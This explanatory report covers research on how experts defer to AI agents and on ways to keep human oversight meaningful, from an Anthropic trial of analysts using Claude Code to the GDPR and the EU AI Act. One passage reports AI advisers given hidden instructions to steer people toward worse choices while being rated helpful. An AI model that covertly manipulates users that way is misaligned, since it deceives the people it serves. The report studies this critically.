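In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial of how far experts defer to an AI agent and whether their own accounts reveal this deference. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts who estimate cause and effect from data to evaluate a fictional cooperative's advisory service for farmers. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The cooperative's board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

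The analysts had to make four choices before they could recommend anything, and each had two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels in enrolled and other farms, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members of the cooperative |
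| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. So together, the choices could determine whether the service passed the board's test.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, leave the data alone and give up its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent was assigned to favour it than when the agent was assigned to favour the alternative.

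On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

A fifth coin flip set the agent's view on the final recommendation. Its effect was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So an analyst could reach the final recommendation by her own reasoning, but from numbers that the agent's preferences had largely determined.

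Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

This works like changing the applicant's postcode to test whether a language model's rationale is faithful. When the researchers changed the agent's preference, the analysts' choices changed with it, but most of their accounts didn't mention the preference, so by this test those accounts were unfaithful.

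The 15% figure doesn't necessarily mean the analysts were dishonest. People who have to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. The analysts may also have found the agent's arguments convincing, in which case those arguments really were their reasons. But had the coin landed the other way, most of them would have chosen the other option and given the arguments for that one. An argument for yield per hectare can't explain why an analyst preferred it to yield per unit of cost if she would have accepted the opposite argument just as readily.

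The trial has several limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. The analysts were also new to farming, whereas an agricultural economist might have had firm views on how to measure productivity. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which a company wouldn't normally do. An agent without such instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents also favor certain options, although they may argue for them less one-sidedly.

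That consistency is also a problem when a board asks a second analyst to check the first one's report. If both use the same agent, they may agree because it favours the same options each time. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that either analyst had thought the choices through.

The agent in this trial was honest, unlike some of the AI advisers in an experiment that Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss everyday decisions with the advisers, some of which had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. In the financial decisions, these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet at least 78% of participants called them helpful. People's own ratings of an adviser are therefore a poor guide to whether it served them well.

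### Better work with a worse explanation

The agent may have greatly improved the analysts' work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses by a group who worked without AI and in 6% of those done with AI. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

This comparison was not randomised. 新智元 reports that the 11 people in the group without AI had chosen not to use it. The percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but people who decline a coding agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, motivation or how they usually work.

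Other evidence points the other way. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. So an agent doesn't reliably prevent flaws, and how much people delegate probably matters.

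If the benefit in the farming trial was real, the agent made the estimate more trustworthy by correcting errors in the code. But the choice between two measures of productivity has no right answer, so following the agent there is not over-reliance as defined earlier, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will find nothing wrong. An analyst working alone might have made a coding error but been able to explain why she chose yield per hectare. With the agent, her code is correct and her written reasons are more polished, but they no longer show why the report used that measure.

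Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Before he signs an analysis, he wants to be able to say why each choice suits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. This is a useful standard because a signatory can say how the conclusions might change only by examining the alternatives she rejected. Examining them would improve her justification even if she still couldn't say what first led her to her choice.

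### More questions, smaller black boxes

Perhaps the person should take part before the machine reaches its answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how many "real" questions the person is asked. A question is real if different answers could lead to different outputs, not counting the option of stopping the machine altogether.

They illustrate their three arrangements with software that plans a route for a driver:

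- In trivial monitoring, the software presents one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- In an endpoint action, it presents several routes and she picks one. It asks one real question, and her answer is the output.
- In an involved interaction, she takes part throughout, from where and when to travel to the type of route and the number of stops. The software asks several real questions and does more work after each answer.

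An approval button can involve either trivial monitoring or an endpoint action. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer rejects that recommendation. If her rejection only stops the process, she is trivially monitoring it. If it means that the applicant gets the loan, she has determined the outcome, which is an endpoint action.

The idea comes from computability theory, where an "oracle machine" is an abstract computer that can pause and get an answer from an outside source, here a person. The machine's work between questions may be opaque, but each question is one a person can understand, and it gives some information about what the machine is doing at that point. A lender's model might ask whether to ignore a missed payment that the bank caused, then whether to average the applicant's income over three months or twelve. Anyone who reads the exchange learns that the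 missed payment and the income period could both affect the result.

Asking in stages is also easier for the person. Chiodo and colleagues point out that one list of every combination of answers could in principle replace 20 yes-or-no questions, but it would have 2²⁰ entries, more than a million.

The farming trial shows a weakness in this approach. The analysts spent about an hour going back and forth with the agent, and at least four of its questions were real, because the answers changed the estimate. This was an involved interaction in form, but the agent usually supplied the answer along with the question. Chiodo and colleagues list automation bias among the ways these arrangements fail, and warn that biases can accumulate over many decision points. More real questions give the person more chances to shape the result, but she may not use them.

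### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction makes a decision easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign, a trade-off they call "unavoidable". In an endpoint action, the person decides to use the machine and then decides what to do with its output, so her part is clear. In an involved interaction, each answer affects the next question, so after 20 exchanges it is hard to tell which of them led to a bad outcome. Even a record of every answer might not show the effect of each.

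The trade-off doesn't follow from their definitions, however, and the lender's points score is a counterexample. This is an endpoint action, since one loan officer makes one decision at the end, but the model is fully explainable because anybody can read the score, and the officer's part is clear. The trade-off can arise only where the machine's own work is opaque, as it is in many of the systems they have in mind.

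When the machine is opaque, part of the problem is practical. If the software always gives the same output for the same answers, an investigator can replay the case with one answer changed. Testing 20 yes-or-no answers one at a time takes 20 replays. But suppose the lender refuses anyone with either irregular income or high debts, and the officer has described the income as irregular while the software has classed the debts as high. Changing either judgement alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to have mattered. Testing every pair of answers would take another 190 replays, and testing every combination would take more than a million. In an open conversation, a changed answer may also lead to a question the officer wasn't asked the first time. Replays can therefore show who contributed what in a short, structured exchange, but often not in a long conversation.

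Assigning responsibility doesn't always require this kind of tracing, though. Chiodo and colleagues discuss British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the court divided liability in proportion to exposure. A hospital and a software company could similarly agree in advance who answers for each part of a decision. The trade-off is real when tracing causes through an opaque system, but much weaker when deciding who must answer for the result.

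Even a clear answer can be unfair. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Because this was trivial monitoring, the responsible person was easy to identify, and criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, not Uber. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this outcome well. Data & Society uses a similar term, "liability sponges", for users who must supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do it.

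### When the machine supplies the reasons

Explanations can also affect whom people blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on. A system that produces a post hoc explanation seems to have reasons, so people may blame it and overlook the company that designed it. There is evidence that people blame algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges.

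Blame can also shift to the person the decision affects. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been below its limit. This is useful, but it suggests that she controlled the result, when she may have been unable to reduce her debts and had no say in the limit. Lima and colleagues fear that companies could exploit this impression, since companies choose which explanations people see.

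Lima and colleagues' argument is about perceptions, whereas Chiodo and colleagues' is about tracing causes, so the two could need different remedies. Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models, along with binding regulation to stop designers escaping responsibility. A lender could also name whoever set the debt limit in each explanation, which might make the applicant less likely to blame herself or the software. The evidence Lima and colleagues cite shows that people blame algorithms, but it is less clear how much an explanation adds to that blame.

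Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask what the law wants reasons for in the first place. They find four functions:

1. Reasons lead to better and more just decisions, because somebody who must justify a decision tends to make it more slowly and carefully.
2. They support due process by giving people something specific to challenge.
3. They respect human agency. The person affected gets treated as somebody who is owed reasons, and the decision-maker acts as a person with reasons of her own.
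4. They strengthen the decision-maker's authority, since people accept a decision more readily if it comes with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine explanations serve only one purpose of giving reasons well, which is getting people to accept decisions. Having to give reasons pushes a human decision-maker to be careful, because she cares about her reputation and about what happens on appeal. This pressure doesn't apply to a model, and an explanation produced after the model has computed its output can't make that output more careful. They also doubt that lawyers would recognise these explanations as reasons. Persuading people to accept a decision is dangerous if the explanation is unreliable or manipulative. They conclude that a right to an explanation from an AI system could sometimes do more harm than good.

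They seem too pessimistic about due process. If the points score shows the applicant that the bank's own mistake lost her points, she has what she needs to appeal. An unfaithful rationale citing irregular income would lead her to contest the wrong thing. For due process, faithfulness seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine gives the reasons.

A human reviewer could restore the pressure of having to give reasons, but only if she feels it before she decides. The analysts in the farming trial wrote their justifications after the task. If a loan officer accepts the AI's recommendation and then asks a language model to draft her reasons, the applicant gets a well-written letter, but the need to explain the decision had no effect on how she made it.

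### Records that make an account checkable

An organisation needs at least three timestamped records to check a signatory's account of a decision: her first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision. Suppose a loan officer writes "approve" before she sees the AI's recommendation, the AI recommends refusal because of the missed payment, and she then refuses the loan, giving irregular income as her reason. With all three records, her manager can see that she changed her mind after seeing the recommendation and that her stated reason differs from the AI's, and can ask her about both. If her first judgement were not recorded, she would seem to have agreed with the AI all along.

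The first judgement also needs a short reason, because the agent in the farming trial influenced both the arguments and the choices. The log should also include what the AI argued and which alternatives it mentioned, so that a manager can look for the AI's phrases in the signed account. KIberblick recommends that teams also record which alternatives they examined themselves. When an agent does the analysis, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, adds to this record the methods the agent used, the files it opened and whether somebody can reproduce the results.

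These records have limits. An officer in a hurry can type "approve" without reading the file, and the surgeon with the augmented-reality display has no separate first judgement to record. The order of events also doesn't prove what caused a change, because the officer may have gone back to the file after seeing the recommendation and noticed the irregular income herself.

To measure the AI's influence, an organisation has to do something closer to what Herdağdelen and colleagues did, such as hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. If a bank's officers refuse 30% of applicants when they can't see the recommendation and 40% when they can, it changes the result for at least one applicant in ten. The comparison can't identify those applicants, but if none of the officers' written reasons mentions the AI, the bank knows that some of those reasons are incomplete.

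## Other ways to divide the work between people and AI

Most of the failures described so far come from using AI as an adviser, where a person sees the AI's recommendation and then makes the final decision. The person has to judge both the case and whether the AI is right about it, and people are often much worse at the second task. Other arrangements remove the second task or make it easier, so they can show whether human involvement itself causes the failures or whether using AI as an adviser does.

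### Judging separately

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

They tested the procedure on 10 existing datasets rather than with real teams. The datasets contained people's answers with and without AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They combined the unaided answers of pairs of people with the AI's answers and compared the results with those of people who had received advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average).

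Four of the datasets also included people who had seen explanations, which allowed 16 more comparisons. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, which is close to guessing, so they were no help as tiebreakers.

The tree did better mainly because it used good advice more often. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such disagreements.

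But the tree was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker supported the first person only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. A hospital that employs a reviewer mainly to catch rare but dangerous AI errors might reasonably prefer the adviser arrangement.

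The tree also takes more human work, since it needed a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to AI as adviser, which used only one person per case. A better test would use a second person equally often in both arrangements. It would also use real tiebreakers, who would know that they were seeing only disputed cases and might judge them differently.

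An organisation can limit the cost by using its best people as tiebreakers. When people from the least accurate third went first and someone from the most accurate third broke ties, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice.

### When the tree beats the AI alone

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if both people would be right, or if only one of them would be but the AI is right too:

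Accuracy of the tree = p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the tree's accuracy is 0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.85 = 0.881, which is better than either alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 0.919. That is much better than one person but worse than the AI. Setting the tree's accuracy equal to a gives the break-even point:

a = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

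For p = 0.75 this is 0.90, so the tree improves on any AI that is right less than 90% of the time. For people who are right 90% of the time, the break-even point is almost 99%.

The override formula gives the same result. The tree overrides the AI only when both people disagree with it, which happens for p² of its wrong answers and (1 − p)² of its right ones. With p = 0.75, the ratio of these two rates is 9, exactly the ratio required to override an AI with 90% accuracy. One person who overrode the AI whenever she disagreed with it would have a ratio of only 3, and requiring a second independent person to agree squares that ratio.

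Errors are rarely independent, however, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for everybody. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the second person never sees the case. Suppose people are still right 75% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the cases that an 85% accurate AI gets wrong. Even if the two people's errors are otherwise independent, the tree's accuracy falls from 88.1% to 85.1%, barely better than the AI alone.

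This probably explains the results of an earlier paper by the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared the tree with a majority vote of three people in six datasets. The tree was 2 to 10 points more accurate and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but in every dataset it was less accurate than the AI alone. So the tree is a good replacement for a panel of experts, but it doesn't always justify keeping people involved.

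The tree has a clearer advantage when somebody has to explain the decision. At least one person reached the final answer without seeing the AI's, so her reasons can't have come from its arguments, as many of the analysts' reasons did in the farming trial. Any dissenting view is also on record. But her reasons don't fully explain the outcome. If a loan officer and a model both favour refusal, no second officer looks at the application, so the model's answer has affected the result even if nobody can explain that answer.

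### Why no rule for combining judgements is always safe

The tree works best when people and the AI make different mistakes. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any guarantee about combined judgements requires some assumption of this kind.

In Peng and colleagues' theorem, each participant (a person or an AI) estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The estimates are calibrated, meaning that when a participant gives cases an 80% chance, 80% of them turn out to be yes. A fixed rule turns these estimates alone into a yes-or-no decision, and the goal is to be right as often as possible. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate participant, whatever the cases are like. They show that every reliable rule follows the same participant every time, except possibly when another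 is completely certain.

A hypothetical bank with 20 loan applicants shows what can go wrong.

| Applicants | AI's estimate that they will repay | Loan officer's estimate | Number who repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 12 |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

The AI and the officer are both calibrated. The AI gives 15 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 12 of them do. It gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them repay. The same is true of the officer. If either decided alone and lent to every applicant with an estimated chance above 50%, 15 of the 20 decisions would be right. But if the bank follows whichever of them is more confident, it lends to all six applicants they disagree about, and only 12 decisions are right. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

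The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it. One is for participants' errors to be independent, which nobody can ensure with people and AI. The other is to learn from past cases how the two sets of estimates relate to outcomes. A bank with such records would notice that disputed applicants never repay, and by refusing them it would get 18 of 20 decisions right.

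The exception for certainty suggests limiting the human reviewer to overriding obvious errors, such as a report based on the wrong patient's X-ray. These overrides are also easy to explain because each rests on a specific fact. But people often feel certain when they are wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 16% of the statements that participants rated definitely true were false, and 29% of those they rated definitely false were true.

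### Passing on the hard cases

That experiment mainly tested deferral, in which the system handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had or found information that the estimate didn't reflect. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate indicated certainty than when it was 50%.

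Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated that the best policy was to let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and pass the rest to people. They predicted that this policy would be 75.1% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% for people who always saw its estimate. In a second experiment, this policy and four others all performed within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements passed to them made no significant difference, so people helped mostly by deciding some cases themselves.

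Their earlier study of radiologists reached a similar conclusion. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends assigning cases either to people or to AI, but rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI's advice can be corrected.

The gain is small, less than two points, and it shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best policy would still pass some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

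Deferral also requires a way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time alone and 69.3% with deferral. On 8.9% of the questions the model was wrong and people were right, so perfect deferral would have added almost nine points. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence didn't show which questions to pass to people.

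Xu and colleagues also split the questions on which the model had the lowest confidence into parts, and gave people only the low-confidence parts. On small sets of questions, this raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points in three kinds of task. It did not improve accuracy in detecting deception, perhaps because no single part of a conversation shows whether somebody is lying.

The person may also do worse on the cases the AI passes to her than she would on an ordinary mix. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that when one kind of galaxy was rare in the training images, two of three deferral methods passed on sets in which about 90% of the images were of that kind. They also gave 226 people 150 images each to classify as smooth or not smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half the set, but only 62% when they made up 90%. Recognition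 of the other galaxies also fell when those made up 90% of the set. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have suspected that something was wrong and switched to the other answer. Telling them to expect a lopsided set might help, but Pesenti and colleagues did not test this.

Handing over a case completely can also waste the AI's information about it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which an expert supplies one missing fact and the system combines it with its own information. This is more accurate than letting either decide alone. For example, a doctor might report whether a patient's abdomen is tender and let the model calculate the risk. In the fact-checking experiment, though, even the best possible combination of people's and the AI's estimates was hardly better than deferral.

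With deferral, a person who decides a case without AI advice can give her own reasons. Nobody reviews the cases that the system decides, including those where it is confident and wrong, so those decisions have no human explanation. The system's confidence is also unrelated to who needs reasons, and a lender's model may be most confident about the applicants it refuses. The lender could let the model approve loans but not refuse them, as the insurance company that Buijsman describes does with claims, but staff would then decide some cases that the model would have got right more often.

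### Correcting the AI's intermediate steps

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that lets a reviewer check the concepts behind an answer, not just the answer itself. It first detects concepts that people have named in advance, such as whether a bird has a striped chest, then uses a simple formula to turn them into an answer. If the model misses the stripes, the reviewer can mark them as present, and the model recalculates the answer.

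*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested these models with 705 people. In one study, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, with help from a model that was right on 80% of the emails they saw. Without help, people were right 76% of the time. They were right 81% of the time when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between these kinds of help were not significant overall. When the model was wrong, however, people who could see but not change its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

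The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly a matter of opinion. The second study used two species of sparrow that most people can't tell apart, and concepts that participants could check by looking at the picture. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that letting people correct concepts helps only if the task seems hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls.

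Tests without users make correcting a model look easier than it is. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one correct concept to each image's description raised a related model's accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the kinds of image it most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the right answer, which a real user wouldn't know.

People also change concepts just to see what happens. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), about half of the experts' changes corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features. The experts made fewer changes over time, apparently because they had learned how the model behaved.

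This design helps with explanation because the second stage is an interpretable model, so anybody can see how the concepts led to the answer. A log of the corrections also separates the person's contribution from the model's. If a loan officer changes "missed a payment" from yes to no and the recommendation changes to approval, her part in the decision is clear. But the first stage is still opaque, so she can see that the model detected a missed payment but not why. She also can't enter a reason that isn't one of the model's concepts. Somebody has to choose those concepts and label thousands of examples to train the model.

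### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing keeps the AI as an adviser but makes it harder to accept the advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

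When the AI was wrong, these three procedures together reduced the share of answers that followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so bad advice still made people much less accurate.

Over all the questions, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, not a significant difference. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice. That could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

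The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. For everyone else, forcing made no significant difference to how well they handled the AI's errors. People who handled these errors worse tended to like the system more, so an organisation that chooses a design by asking its staff may pick the wrong one.

Later results are mixed. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Asking people to judge first is the only kind of forcing that helps with explanation, because it leaves a record of their unaided view.

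### Learning from results

People might also become better at using advice if they found out whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analyzes Vaccaro's data. When people got both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = +0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to +0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11).

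People may need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to trust. But no experiment in the set compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. The dot-counting experiment did make this comparison, and people who got both the explanation and the true numbers did no better than people who got only the algorithm's estimate.

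Trivia tournaments offer a more encouraging example. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI systems they chose. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer before seeing what two AI systems suggested, then gave a final answer. Teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% as they played more rounds. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer even though neither the players nor the AI had it at first.

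In another part of the game, teams could also stop an AI system from answering on its own. They had seen which systems made mistakes, and eight of the nine teams gained points this way. But when one AI system agreed with the players' wrong first answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The organisers also designed the questions so that people and AI would have different strengths, which made teamwork more likely to help than it would be in most jobs.

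Feedback can give a reviewer a better reason to follow or reject advice, such as knowing that the system often fails on a certain kind of case, though it doesn't make an opaque model explainable. But a loan officer, unlike a trivia player, may wait years for feedback, and she never gets it for the applicants she refused.

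## What makes human oversight meaningful in law and in practice

A lender can't choose between these arrangements on accuracy alone, because European and British law treat a decision differently if no person took a real part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and are based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber was fined €825 million over automated decisions of this kind.

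### Credit scores in the EU's highest court

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person simply approve an automated result. A bank had refused somebody a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe one for a decision it hadn't made, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

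In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection regulator CNIL, Barot (2024) writes that the court found the bank employees' involvement not meaningful because they always followed the score. The ruling was narrower, since it concerned the agency's score and set no test for how carefully an employee must review one.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual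 explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible rationale written afterwards would not be enough. But the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers. A lender whose staff really review each case may therefore owe applicants less explanation than one that fully automates its decisions.

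### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations which cases count.

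The Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Giving someone an approval button would be enough to avoid that classification, even if they never rejected anything.

For other organisations, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, says the reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, and take the relevant data into account. She also needs the authority to alter it and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The ICO expects this review for every decision. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

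Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant automated decisions have had the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) points out that these safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. Yet a real reviewer doesn't always protect the applicant as well as the safeguards do. A loan officer, for example, may read the whole file, have full authority and still end up close to the AI's recommendation because she saw it first. For public authorities, Huq considers an older rule, the Tameside duty, which requires them to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts.

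### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

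Sterz and colleagues find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias, when exhaustion and other biases also matter. They add that the article covers understanding the system's output but not its input. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained in AI but still did much worse when some of its recommendations were wrong.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it covers cases where a person made the final decision. But reviewers may not know what role the AI played, as was true of the analysts in the farming trial, so an organisation can't rely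 on their memory for the explanation.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026.

| Duty | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Applies, but organisations now only have to support its development |
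| Oversight of listed uses, such as credit scoring (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2027 | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Date unchanged, but practical effect unclear |

Article 86 is unclear because it depends on which systems are high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. An applicant refused a loan could cite the article today, but the lender could reply that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk until December 2027.

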